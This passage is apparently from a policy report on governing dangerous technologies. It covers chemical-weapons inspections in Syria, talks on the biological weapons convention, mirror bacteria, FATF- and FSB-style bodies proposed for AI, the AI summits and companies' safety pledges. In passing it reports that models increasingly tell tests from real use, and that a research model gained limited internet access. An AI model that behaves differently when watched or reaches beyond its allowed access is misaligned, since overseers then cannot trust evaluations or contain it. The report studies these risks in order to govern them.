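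Rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024, and the new government let inspectors in. More than 100 locations may have had some part in the chemical weapons programme. In May 2026 Syrian teams working with inspectors found more than 70 rockets and aerial bombs, along with ingredients for sarin, according to The National's *Syria finds remnants of Assad's chemical weapons* (2026). UN News' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026) reports that some were rockets of the type used in Ghouta.

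Even a cooperative government can lose evidence. In January 2026 inspectors went to a military base near Aleppo to examine 75 suspicious gas cylinders and found them gone. Syrian officials said the cylinders had been removed on 24 December and reportedly destroyed by a local scrapyard.

### Ukraine, Sudan and unpaid dues

The OPCW's power to name those responsible for an attack does not automatically extend beyond Syria. Its experts have found CS, a tear gas that the treaty bans as a weapon of war, in samples from the battlefield in Ukraine. The British government, in its *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*, accuses Russia of using it and wants independent investigators to identify those responsible, which member states would have to authorise. Fernando Arias, then head of the OPCW, told governments that his staff had "no authority to act on its own initiative"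 over reports of chemical attacks in Sudan's civil war.

The OPCW also depends on its members' money. In November 2026 its new head, Sabrina Dallafior, announced that a quarter of the year's budget was missing, largely because the United States had not paid its full share (Deutsch, *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis*, 2026). The United States had paid only 20 percent of its 17 million euro share by October, and the OPCW had used up a reserve of 8 million (The Times of Israel, *Missing US payments leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis*, 2026). Dallafior told every division to pause operations from 1 December, including deployments to Syria.

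A government can therefore weaken the inspectorate without winning a vote or leaving the treaty. The BWC's tiny support unit costs less to maintain, but it does not carry out inspections.

### New talks on the biological convention

After two decades with no progress on verification, BWC members set up a working group in 2022. Its draft report proposes a body of scientific advisers, a scheme to help poorer countries, and further talks on verification. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), a series of daily reports by the researcher Richard Guthrie, records that negotiators had agreed, at least informally, on 93.5 percent of the text by the end of August 2026. The group decides by consensus, and the agreed parts bind nobody unless members accept the whole report.

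The remaining disputes are long-standing. Importing countries want to challenge refusals to sell them biological equipment, while exporters insist on deciding for themselves what to sell. Iran and Russia objected to parts of the draft in earlier sessions, and in August the United States raised questions about making verification legally binding.

The last session runs from 7 to 11 December 2026, ahead of a review conference in 2027. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, warned that without agreement "the whole process risks imploding". Some delegates have privately wondered whether a different forum might work better. Guthrie thinks the obvious choice is the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which bans the use of biological weapons.

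### The American offer of AI verification

In September 2025, President Donald Trump surprised diplomats when he told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the BWC by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". Russia called the proposal "brilliant". Fluegel saw a political opportunity, since the United States had resisted talks on verification for more than twenty years, but reported that no specialist expected AI to solve the problem by itself.

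Very little followed. *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026), published by The Trench and written by a disarmament researcher who has attended BWC meetings for 29 years, found that Washington had published no plan and submitted no paper to the working group. At a lunchtime event that American officials held in Geneva on 15 December 2025, Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's senior arms control official, suggested that AI could help governments fill in their annual reports, flag worrying research and screen DNA orders. He said little about verification except that AI could "possibly support" it eventually, and he did not mention AI in his closing call for new thinking on the subject.

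AI might well help analysts spot unusual purchases or publications, but it can analyse only the information it receives, and BWC members have not agreed to supply much. A government that hides a laboratory will also leave it out of the data. The American questions in August 2026 therefore matter more than the lack of a technical plan, because a verification system needs members who are obliged to open their records and sites.

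### Mirror life

Biologists have tried to prevent the danger of mirror bacteria before anybody can create them. Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a left and a right hand. Life on Earth builds its proteins almost entirely from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would reverse both. Nobody has made one, but chemists have made mirror-image proteins, including enzymes that copy mirror-image DNA.

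In December 2024, 38 scientists, including two Nobel laureates, argued in the journal *Science* that nobody should make mirror bacteria. Some of them had worked towards making such bacteria themselves, including Kate Adamala, a biologist at the University of Minnesota, who gave up her project to build a mirror cell.

The immune system recognises germs largely by the shapes of their molecules. The scientists argue that the enzymes that cut up an invader's proteins would mostly fail on mirror-image ones, so the body might produce few antibodies. Viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not infect mirror bacteria, and many microbes that eat bacteria could not digest them. Mirror bacteria could not use many common nutrients, but they could live on some that have no left- or right-handed form, such as glycerol, and engineers could enable them to use others. The scientists could not rule out lethal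 infections in a large share of plant and animal species, including humans.

The scientists also doubted that anyone could reliably contain mirror bacteria. A laboratory might design a strain that needs an artificial nutrient to survive, but another laboratory could remove that safeguard. The scientists thought a mirror bacterium was at least ten years away and recommended that funders not support attempts to make one.

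The weakest part of the argument against creating mirror bacteria is probably the claim that they could grow outside the laboratory. They might find too little food and lose out to ordinary microbes. No one can test this without creating the organism, and much of the evidence comes from studies of single molecules. But the scientists' case does not require them to be right about growth. Chemists can already make mirror-image drugs without mirror cells, so the benefits of creating the cells are small compared with the harm of an irreversible mistake.

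Support for the limit has grown since. In February 2025, at a conference at Asilomar in California, many scientists and others endorsed a statement against creating mirror life unless research convincingly shows that it would be safe. Later that year, UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee recommended a precautionary worldwide moratorium. None of these statements is binding.

A voluntary halt has a better chance of working for mirror bacteria than for most dangerous technologies. No army has them and no company sells them, so countries lose little by holding back. Unlike the countries in the ten-country example, they may gain enough from their own restraint to hold back without a treaty. Biologists set a precedent in 1974, when leading researchers asked colleagues to suspend some experiments that combined DNA from different species. Laboratories largely complied until participants at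 a meeting at Asilomar the next year agreed on safety rules.

A voluntary halt on making mirror bacteria works only if every laboratory that could make them complies, and the number of such laboratories will grow as the methods get cheaper. If 100 laboratories could make a mirror bacterium, and each had an independent 1 percent chance of doing so, the chance that at least one would make it would be 63 percent. Nobody has the job of checking whether laboratories comply, or the power to punish one that does not.

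Scientists also disagree about where the halt should begin. Some want to stop work on a mirror-image version of the ribosome, which builds proteins in cells, because it would be a major step towards a mirror cell. But such a ribosome would also make it much easier to produce mirror-image drugs, which the body breaks down slowly. Ting Zhu, a Chinese biochemist whose laboratory makes mirror-image enzymes, has defended research on mirror-image molecules as distinct from creating mirror life.

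The Biological Weapons Convention does not settle whether building mirror bacteria is allowed. A company that built one to make medicines could claim a peaceful purpose, and the convention has no inspectors to check the claim.

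## Standard-setting bodies for finance, and the proposal for one on AI

Leaders used summit declarations to found two standard-setting bodies for finance, the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) in 1989 to work against money laundering and the Financial Stability Board (FSB) in 2009 to look for dangers to the financial system. This avoided the delay that a treaty can involve. The Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, took effect more than four years after states first signed it. A country that ignores the FATF can lose much of its access to foreign banks, while one that ignores the FSB risks little more than criticism.

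In late 2026, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, proposed a board for governing AI like the Financial Stability Board (FSB), and Robert Trager, who studies AI governance at the University of Oxford, proposed a body like the Financial Action Task Force (FATF).

### How the FATF began

Money laundering means disguising the proceeds of crime as legitimate income. Launderers can choose the country with the laxest banks, so strict rules in one country mostly move the business elsewhere. In July 1989 the leaders of the G7, a group of seven large industrial democracies, took up the problem in Paris because of the growing drug trade. In a short passage of their declaration, they convened a task force to study it and report by April 1990. Trager (2026) notes in *Foreign Affairs* that the French and American leaders backed the idea.

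The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) began with 16 members, made up of the G7 countries, the European Commission and eight other countries. Its first report, *Financial Action Task Force on Money Laundering* (1990), drew on working groups that studied launderers' methods and the legal questions. It made 40 recommendations, such as making it a crime to launder drug money and having banks identify their customers and report suspicious transactions.

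Until 2019, the task force had a temporary mandate, which governments renewed every few years. They widened its work in 1996 to cover the proceeds of all serious crimes and in 2001 to cover the financing of terrorism. The FATF was founded quickly, but it acquired the power that made it influential only eleven years later, in 2000, when it published its first list of uncooperative countries.

### Reviews, lists and banks

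The FATF assesses countries rather than individual banks. A team of officials from other countries reads a government's laws, visits for two or three weeks, and interviews its regulators, police and bankers. The team then grades whether the country's laws contain each of the 40 recommendations. A second set of grades, added in 2013, covers whether the laws work, for example whether prosecutors convict launderers and courts confiscate their money.

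A country with poor grades usually has a year to improve. If it does not, FATF members can put it on the grey list, for countries that have agreed to a plan to correct their weaknesses, or on the black list, for the worst cases. North Korea, Iran and Myanmar have been on the black list in recent years. The FATF requires its members to apply extra checks to transactions with blacklisted countries.

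Banks often go further than the rules require. Trager explains that a bank that mishandles a high-risk customer can face fines of billions of dollars and lose the relationships it needs to make payments in dollars. Suppose a bank earns 1 million dollars a year in a listed country and has a 1 percent chance each year of a 500 million dollar fine for a mistake there. The expected fine is 5 million dollars a year, so the bank is better off leaving, even if nearly all its customers there are honest. The FATF does not need the power to fine banks, because national regulators already make them afraid of mistakes and its lists identify the countries where mistakes are most likely.

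The Financial Action Task Force has grown from 16 members to 40, and about 200 countries and territories have committed themselves to its standards. The United States, China and every other major financial centre take part, although the members suspended Russia in 2023.

### What a listing does to a country

Researchers disagree about how much grey-listing reduces international financial flows. A 2021 International Monetary Fund paper by Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold estimated that it cuts capital inflows by an average of 7.6 percent of a country's annual output. A 2016 analysis of payment records by Matthew Collin and colleagues at the Center for Global Development found a smaller effect. Grey-listed countries received up to 10 percent fewer payments from abroad, but the number they sent did not change. A third group of economists found no clear effect on international bank lending. Countries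 often enter the list when their institutions are already in trouble, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of listing.

The evidence that listing changes laws is stronger. The political scientist Julia Morse found that listed countries made terrorist financing a crime sooner than comparable unlisted countries. While Pakistan was on the grey list, from June 2018 to October 2022, its parliament passed more than a dozen laws on financial crime, and a court convicted Hafiz Saeed of financing terrorism. India and the United States accuse Saeed of organising the 2008 attacks on Mumbai.

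Critics object that poor countries bear most of the burden. They have made up most of the grey list, although much of the world's laundered money passes through rich financial centres. When banks withdraw, migrants pay more to send money home and charities struggle to pay their staff. The FATF partly accepted the criticism in October 2024. It decided to concentrate on its own members, on high-income countries and on countries with large financial sectors, and to give the poorest countries two years to improve instead of one.

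The FATF's 40 members still settle its standards and lists by consensus. Most of the 200 countries and territories committed to the standards belong only to regional bodies, which take part in discussions. All 15 countries and territories on the first list, in June 2000, were non-members. One of them, Russia, changed its laws, left the list in 2002 and became a member in 2003. The FATF thus gave Russia a strong reason to comply with its rules, but Russia had no say in them until it had complied.

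### The London summit and the Financial Stability Board

The FSB was created in response to the financial crisis that followed the collapse of the American bank Lehman Brothers in September 2008. On 2 April 2009 the leaders of the G20, which includes large developing economies such as China, India and Brazil, met in London at a summit chaired by Gordon Brown, the British prime minister. They turned the Financial Stability Forum, which G7 finance ministers had set up ten years earlier, into the FSB, with more members and a broader mandate.

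Brown's summit played a smaller part in creating the board than its date suggests. G20 leaders had already called for a wider Forum at a meeting in Washington in November 2008, and the Forum had invited the new members in March 2009. Brown's role is clearer in the summit's 1.1 trillion dollar package of loans and other support for the world economy, for which he had lobbied leaders in Europe and the Americas. The crisis gave governments a reason to act, and they could enlarge the Forum instead of designing a new body.

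The Financial Stability Board brings together authorities from 24 countries and jurisdictions and consults about 70 others, according to its *FSB Chair warns of risks arising from frontier Artificial Intelligence (AI) models* (2026). Its members accept peer reviews, as members of the Financial Action Task Force do, but they decide by consensus, and the board's charter creates no legal obligations. In 2011 the board named Libya and Venezuela as uncooperative in sharing information but imposed no penalty.

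The FSB has more influence where regulators already want to act. Each year it publishes a list of banks so large that their failure would endanger the financial system, and national regulators make those banks hold extra capital. Governments are less reliable about adopting rules that might put their own banks at a disadvantage. In January 2025, for example, British regulators postponed new capital rules by a year because they did not know what the United States would do.

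### Carney's technology stability board

Carney led Canada's central bank and then Britain's, and he chaired the FSB from 2011 to 2018. He had compared AI with the financial crisis before he proposed a board for AI. In June 2026 President Donald Trump told Anthropic, an American AI company, to block foreigners from its most advanced models. *Canada's Carney compares Anthropic shutdown to 2008 financial crisis* (Stan, 2026) reports that Carney saw the resulting shutdown as proof of the danger of relying on a few models. At their summit in Evian that month, G7 leaders asked finance officials, regulators and cybersecurity experts to assess how frontier AI could affect financial stability. The leaders also discussed a scheme to give "trusted partners" access to American models, according to *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (The Straits Times).

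Carney suggested the board in mid-September, after the Hugging Face break-in and public warnings by AI researchers. Narcity's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* reports that his AI minister, Evan Solomon, said a "technology stability board" would evaluate models before their release. The FSB does nothing comparable, since it has no examiners who visit banks. A board that tested models would need technical staff, computing power and access to companies' unreleased systems, so governments would have to give it much more than they gave the FSB. In November Carney described a more modest minimum, saying that countries should develop ways to monitor AI and share lessons from incidents, according to NDTV's *Canada PM Says Lack Of Global Governance On AI An "Enormous Risk"*.

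Canada has since held many meetings and signed several statements:

- On 18 September Solomon convened ministers from like-minded countries, and four days later he discussed the board with the G7.
- In October Canada and Britain agreed to work on compatible security standards for AI. The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *UK-Canada Renewed AI Security Partnership*, which carries the text, also mentions Britain's plan to put AI at the centre of its G20 presidency in 2027.
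- The same month, G7 finance officials said they would rehearse their response to an AI emergency, but EconoTimes' *G7 Plans Tabletop Exercises on Artificial Intelligence Risks* (2026) reports that they set no date.
- On 17 November Carney met President Xi Jinping of China. The Canadian account of the meeting mentions closer cooperation but no mechanism or timetable, according to EconoTimes' *Carney Calls for Global AI Governance After Xi Jinping Talks* (2026).
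- Canada also joined a voluntary declaration, led by France, on sharing information about serious AI incidents. Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* quotes the law professor Florian Martin-Bariteau, who thinks it will never work without regulators to follow it up.

None of this has produced a board. On 3 December, days after a cyberattack on Canadian government systems, Solomon said one was urgently needed but would not say whether it was certain to happen, according to Global News' *AI minister says Canada urgently needs global safety board* (2026). Canada has also been unsure how far to lead. Karadeglija (2026), in *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*, reports that when reporters asked Solomon in September whether Canada was leading internationally, he pointed to domestic legislation and a 150 million dollar investment in safer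 AI.

The FSB's current chair, Andrew Bailey, also wants governments to act on AI, but not to begin with regulation. In August he warned G20 finance ministers that many countries had no procedures for managing the release of advanced models, which could make cyberattacks faster and cheaper. A month later he argued that people must understand and control powerful systems before they turn to regulation (Harding, 2026, *Enhanced AI testing trumps regulation, says Bank of England governor*).

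### Trager's version, with a penalty

Trager also wants leaders or ministers to found a body by declaration, and he thinks they could do it within months. But his body would have a penalty like the FATF's. It would work in four steps:

1. Members agree on public safety standards. They might ban models that pose serious biological risks or threaten critical infrastructure, and require outside safety tests. AI systems could develop their successors with little human involvement only under strict supervision, and people would have to be able to stop the process.
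2. Each government writes the standards into its own law and enforces them on its own companies.
3. The body judges whether each government has done so, certifies those that have, and lists those that have not.
4. Members limit trade in AI with the listed countries.

The trade limits would apply to both imports and exports. Members could refuse AI products from companies whose supply chains run through poorly regulated countries. They could also refuse to sell those countries advanced chips, cloud computing or the most capable models. The Netherlands could withhold chip-printing machines, Germany optical equipment, South Korea memory chips, and Japan and Taiwan chipmaking materials. Countries that met the standards would get easier access to models, computing power and trade agreements.

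Like the Montreal Protocol's trade ban, this would put countries that stayed outside at a greater disadvantage as more countries joined. But the Montreal ban required little sacrifice from its members, whereas members of Trager's proposed body might have to give up some of the best AI models or their most valuable exports.

Banks also give FATF members some help by avoiding listed countries, because they fear penalties. A chipmaker would have a similar fear only if its own government punished illegal sales as severely as financial regulators punish banks. Without such penalties, chipmakers would have a strong incentive to keep selling.

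### Whether the United States and China would join

Trager estimates that the two countries hold more than four-fifths of the world's computing power for AI. Many analysts think a standards body would achieve little without both governments, according to Reporter.gr's *Το «Group Chat» των ισχυρών του κόσμου*, which draws on interviews in The Wall Street Journal. The same report notes that the governments pressing hardest for global rules mostly use AI made elsewhere.

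Trump told the UN General Assembly in September that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. China speaks more favourably of global rules, but it has started its own World AI Cooperation Organization, with 38 countries, to spread AI in the developing world, according to Perfil's *El lastre geopolítico de la gobernanza de la IA*. GZERO Media's *The world isn't governing AI fast enough* (2026) reports that the political analyst Ian Bremmer concluded, after conversations around the General Assembly, that neither country was willing to slow down.

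Trager thinks the United States and China might still join, especially if their trading partners did. A Bulgarian summary of the article, *"Сив списък" за AI като при прането на пари*, adds that membership would make it easier for the two countries to sell technology abroad, and that in November Trump said he and Xi had agreed on joint safeguards. Trager would give both countries permanent seats in a core group that decides by consensus, but would not exempt them from the rules.

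That design could make the rules unenforceable against them, because each could block a finding against itself. Consensus has had this effect in the FATF, where Ukraine's requests to put Russia on the black list failed even after the FATF suspended Russia's membership. The United States has also stayed off both the black and grey lists, although FATF reviewers criticised it in 2006 and 2016 for letting people set up companies without disclosing who really owned them. Congress required disclosure in 2021, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted all domestic companies.

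The trade limits might also fail against the largest powers. Taiwan and South Korea rely on American protection, and the United States showed in June that it could cut off foreigners' access to its models. It already uses lists for its own purposes. In mid-November it began requiring licences to export advanced AI chips to Singapore and four other countries, in most cases because it suspected that chips were reaching China. Singapore's prime minister said his government could help American officials check companies there, according to The Straits Times' *US sees Singapore as setting the standard for AI data centres*. This is good evidence that access to chips can influence a government, but the influence was used by the United States, the country that Trager's body would most need to restrain.

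Members would have more influence over American companies than over the American government. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises a proposal by Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr for middle powers, such as India, Japan and Brazil, to let companies into their combined markets only after safety tests and independent audits. If a developer earns 100, including 30 from those markets, and the tests cost it 10, it gains by complying, whatever its government thinks. But if the tests also delay its models, and it loses 25 to a rival at home as a result, it does better to give up the 30, and the members lose access to its models. Market access therefore works better for inexpensive precautions than for those that would slow a company down in a race.

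Trager argues that the body could still reduce risks from other countries if neither the United States nor China joined. It could also prepare rules for the two to adopt later. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, suggests that they could agree on warning signs and enforceable brakes without trusting each other, though each would need enough confidence that the other was also constrained.

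### Whether national laws show what laboratories do

The body Trager proposes could do much of its checking by reading public laws. For example, it would not need inspectors to find out whether the United States requires companies to report AI incidents. This would avoid the disputes over inspections that defeated the proposed protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention.

Companies may not know what to report even when a law requires them to report. A legal duty might have made OpenAI's leaders examine the warning signs more closely before the Hugging Face break-in, but a foreign reviewer reading American law would have found nothing wrong.

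Finance has the same gap between adopting rules and enforcing them. In 2022 the FATF reported that 76 percent of countries had satisfactory laws, up from 36 percent ten years earlier, but that nearly all of them did poorly or only moderately well at making banks and other firms apply the rules. About 200 billion euros, much of it suspicious, passed through the Estonian branch of Denmark's Danske Bank between 2007 and 2015, although Estonia and Denmark had both committed to the FATF's standards. A manager at the branch raised the alarm.

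Trager would give companies that rent out computing power a role like that of banks. These companies would look for signs of violations on their machines and report them. If every member imposed the same duty, no provider would lose customers to a less strict rival. Over time the members could build a global register of computing power, and leading developers could agree to share information directly.

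Reports from computing providers would tell regulators much more than the laws alone, but providers know less about their customers' work than banks do. A bank can see who paid whom and how much, while a provider can see that a customer used 50,000 chips for two months but can't easily tell whether the resulting model can design a pathogen. Google trains its models on its own machines, so it would be reporting on itself. Trager accepts that the system could not match nuclear inspections, or stop a secret government programme, without tracking chips and visiting sites.

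The United States may also leave some supervision of AI to industry. In July, the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* said that companies and the government might soon agree on a regulator modelled on FINRA, the private body that polices American stockbrokers. An international reviewer would then have to judge how well the government supervised an industry body that supervised the laboratories.

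### Whether reviewers could keep up

Standard-setting bodies can change their rules quickly. The FATF adopted rules on terrorist financing within weeks of the attacks of 11 September 2001, whereas a treaty amendment would have taken years. Trager cites the FATF's response as a model for responding to AI incidents.

FATF reviews are much slower than AI development. The last full round took about a decade, and the FATF wants to finish the current one in six years. If developers release a new generation of models every six months, twelve generations would come out between a country's reviews. The country might then have another year, or two more generations, to correct its failings before the FATF put it on the grey list.

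An AI body could avoid some of this delay because few countries host leading developers. It could review those countries every year and again after any serious incident. Focusing on them would become less useful as the ability to build dangerous models spread, since safety often depends on the least careful country.

Reviewers also need clear requirements to check. In 1990 the FATF could build on principles for identifying customers that banking supervisors had published in December 1988, and bankers knew how to keep the necessary records. AI developers have no test as well established for whether people would lose control of a model. The standards could begin with duties that are easier to define, such as reporting incidents, giving outside testers access and being able to shut a system down.

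## AI summits and company pledges, from Bletchley Park to the proposed Manchester compact

Between November 2023 and February 2026, governments held four summits on AI, at Bletchley Park, Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. Each ended with a declaration that was not legally binding, and at Seoul 16 companies also made safety pledges. The summits started a regular scientific report and a network of government institutes that test AI models, but they created no body that can license, inspect or punish a developer. Andy Burnham, Britain's prime minister since July 2026, wants the G20 to agree on a "Manchester compact" on AI safety in November 2027.

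### Bletchley Park and Seoul

Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, held the first AI summit at Bletchley Park. On 1 November 2023, 28 countries and the European Union declared that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberately or by accident. The UK government's *Countries agree to safe and responsible development of frontier AI* (2023) reports that the signatories were most concerned about cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation. They agreed to cooperate on research but set no limits on what companies could build.

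China's signature on the declaration was the main diplomatic achievement. Its vice-minister of science and technology, Wu Zhaohui, offered to contribute to an international mechanism for governing AI, but also said that all countries "have equal rights to develop and use AI", according to BusinessLIVE's *US, China and scores of governments sign AI safety ‘Bletchley Declaration’* (2023). Wu also joined the closed meeting of governments on the second day, according to the Atlantic Council's *Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks*, although nobody publicly acknowledged this at the time.

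The most practical result was an arrangement, announced by Sunak, that would let ten countries and the EU test new models from eight leading companies before release. China was not part of it. InfoCom, a Greek technology publication, reported that the companies were giving access voluntarily. Sunak also founded Britain's AI Safety Institute, the first government body of its kind.

South Korea and Britain hosted the second summit in Seoul in May 2024. Ten countries and the EU agreed there to link their AI safety institutes, and ministers from 27 countries promised to work on shared thresholds for severe risk before the next summit. China attended but did not sign the ministers' statement, though one Chinese company, Zhipu AI, joined the company pledges.

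### Paris and New Delhi

The French president, Emmanuel Macron, and India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, led the Paris summit in February 2025. About 60 countries, including China, signed a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI. The statement contained none of the thresholds that ministers had promised in Seoul.

The United States and Britain refused to sign the statement, for opposite reasons. The American vice-president, J. D. Vance, warned that heavy regulation could kill the industry and said nobody would win the AI future by "hand-wringing about safety". The British government complained that the statement was vague about global governance and did not deal properly with national security. Critics suspected Britain mainly wanted to stay close to Washington.

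The change in the American position was due in large part to a change of president. Joe Biden's administration had signed the declarations at Bletchley Park and Seoul, and Donald Trump took office three weeks before the Paris summit. But other governments were moving in the same direction. *The G7 Summit Missed an Opportunity for Progress on Global AI Governance* (Shamir and Khullar, 2025) describes a general shift that year from safety towards innovation and competition. The European Union withdrew a proposed AI liability law, and G7 leaders meeting in Canada in June mostly discussed growth and adoption.

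At the New Delhi summit in February 2026, Modi's government focused on spreading the benefits of AI to poorer countries. Eighty-eight countries and international organisations, including the United States, China and Britain, endorsed the declaration. The United States had not changed its mind, since Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the summit, "We totally reject global governance of AI." Companies promised to publish data on how people use their models and to test them in more languages, but neither promise restrains a dangerous model.

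The number of signatories to the summit declarations tripled between Bletchley Park and New Delhi, while the declarations' safety content shrank. The New Delhi declaration demanded little of its signatories and gave them little reason to comply. Switzerland is due to host the next summit in 2027.

### The scientific report and the testing institutes

At Bletchley Park, governments asked the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to lead a review of the evidence on advanced AI. The review became the International AI Safety Report, with an interim version in May 2024 and full editions in January 2025 and February 2026. More than 100 experts worked on the 2026 edition, and over 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of its advisory panel. The United States declined to back that edition, although it had supported the first.

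The 2026 edition reported that models increasingly distinguish between tests and real use. A model that behaves well in testing may therefore behave differently once released, which weakens the case for relying on pre-release tests.

The report makes no recommendations, by design. Each government decides whether to act on its findings because, unlike the assessments of the Montreal Protocol's panels, the report does not feed into votes on binding limits.

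The institutes first met as a network in San Francisco in November 2024. The founding members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. China is not a member. The institutes have tested models together, including AI agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf, to find out whether different teams get the same results. This work is necessary because no inspector can enforce a standard that two laboratories measure differently.

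The network survived the political shift of 2025 by becoming more technical. Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute, and the Trump administration removed "safety" from the name of the American one. In December 2025 the members renamed the network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. Associated Press (2026) reports that the American institute, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, receives about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of its British counterpart's budget.

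The British AI Security Institute still lists the American centre as a partner, so officials have kept working together while their leaders disagreed. But the institute cannot compel a company to hand over a model or delay a release. In October 2026 it set out the safety practices it thought most urgent. Its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) states that it is "not seeking to mandate requirements". The institute hopes that good practice, worked out with developers, will later become formal standards.

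### What the companies promised at Seoul

The 16 companies included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They promised to publish, before the Paris summit, which risks they would consider intolerable and how they would keep their models from reaching that point. If they could not keep a model from reaching it, they committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

Each company sets its own limits and judges whether a model has reached them. Most use capability thresholds, which are stated levels of ability that trigger extra precautions. For example, a company might promise to protect a model better against theft once it could substantially help a novice make a biological weapon.

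Many signatories missed the deadline. Four more companies joined after Seoul, bringing the total to twenty. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a review by the American evaluation group METR, counted only twelve with published policies by December 2025, ten months after the Paris summit.

The published policies are often vague. In a late 2025 study, Lily Stelling and colleagues compared the twelve policies with 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The companies scored between 8 and 35 percent. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would still have scored only 52 percent, so a few weak policies do not fully explain the low scores. However, the study assessed what companies wrote, and a company with a thin policy may still be careful in practice.

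Outsiders have difficulty checking whether companies keep their pledges. Google released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model in March 2025 but published the safety documentation only weeks later. Sixty British lawmakers accused the company of breaking its Seoul commitments, which Google denied. The pledge did not specify when a company had to report, so both sides could defend their interpretation of it.

Outside evaluators also depend on the companies' consent to publish. On 30 November 2026 the Labour MP Liam Byrne told a parliamentary committee that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an evaluator's evidence about how the company uses AI to keep AI safe. A company can have good reasons to redact evidence, since the details might help thieves or rivals, but readers cannot judge those reasons without seeing what was removed.

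### What one company's restraint can achieve

The companies have doubted that they could keep a promise to stop if their rivals did not. OpenAI's policy of April 2025 allows it to adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a commitment to halt training whenever its safety measures lagged behind its models. Jared Kaplan, its chief scientist, told *Time* magazine that such a promise made little sense while competitors raced ahead.

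Both companies nevertheless paused some work that autumn. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, says the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment (how reliably a model does what its developers intend). Mint's *How to stop doomscrolling about AI* cites the delay as one sign that the debate had moved from speculation to regulation.

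The AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development, then estimated how much Anthropic's decision would slow the arrival of dangerous capabilities. Its median estimate was two to three days, or about 5 to 7 percent of the company's 42-day delay. The exact figure deserves little weight because it comes from a model of how AI research progresses, but a small number is plausible for reasons that do not depend on the model's details.

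Suppose the leading company would build a dangerous system in 300 days and its closest rival in 310. If only the leader waits 42 days, it finishes on day 342, but the rival still finishes on day 310, so the danger arrives ten days later and the leader loses its lead. If only the rival waits, the danger arrives no later. It arrives 42 days later only if both wait. In practice, Anthropic also continued its smaller-scale research, which would reduce the effect of the delay further.

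The two-to-three-day estimate is the wrong measure if the aim is to prevent accidents at Anthropic, because six weeks of security work could stop a thief or an escaping model no matter how fast competitors move. As a result of its pause, OpenAI now runs frontier training without live internet access and has a central system that can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. Controls like these might have prevented the Hugging Face break-in if they had been in place a few months earlier.

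A single company can make its own laboratory safer at a tolerable cost, but it can do little about the pace of AI development. Competitors might do better by agreeing to slow down together, but such an agreement could breach competition law unless governments approved it. They would also need a way to check that nobody was training models in secret.

### Regulation that the companies ask for

In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees and executives of leading AI companies called for an international framework that could slow development if risks outran human oversight (Hsiao 2026, *AI researchers urge international safeguards*). Trager writes that the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have asked for treaties and for government measures to control the pace of development, and that governments have largely ignored them.

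In mid-2026, attention in the United States turned to a proposed AI regulator modelled on FINRA, which is funded by stockbrokers and whose rules are approved by a government agency. Such a body could pay enough to hire people who understand the models, which government agencies find difficult, but the companies it supervised would have a strong influence on its rules and budget. Amodei's November essay went further than industry self-regulation. According to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards* (2026), he proposed legislation covering risk assessments, audits, independent evaluators and measures to manage the pace of frontier development.

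Sceptics suspect that such rules would protect the companies proposing them. Alex Krasodomski of Chatham House took this view of Anthropic's public warning in September. In *Is AI really getting out of control?* (2026), he argued that governments should take the warning seriously but not use it as cover for entrenching American laboratories or escalating rivalry with Beijing. Amodei has also pushed for tighter limits on China's access to chips, which would hold back competitors as well as reduce risk.

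Regulation favours incumbents partly through costs that do not vary with company size. A 20 million dollar audit takes 0.04 percent of annual revenue from a company that earns 50 billion, but 40 percent from one that earns 50 million. Lawmakers can mostly avoid this by applying the rules only to the largest training runs. Rules against releasing model weights, the files that let anyone run a model, are harder to make neutral because they would fall mainly on developers who give models away. Hugging Face had to use a freely downloadable model to analyse the attack on the company.

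Commercial motives do not make a proposal wrong. DuPont supported limits on CFCs partly because it was well placed to sell the substitutes, and the Montreal Protocol still worked. A proposal should be judged by whether it also binds the company behind it, as the CFC limits bound DuPont. Amodei's call to manage the pace of frontier development would restrain Anthropic first, so by that test it looks more credible than a licensing scheme that only newcomers would find hard to satisfy.

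### Burnham's proposal

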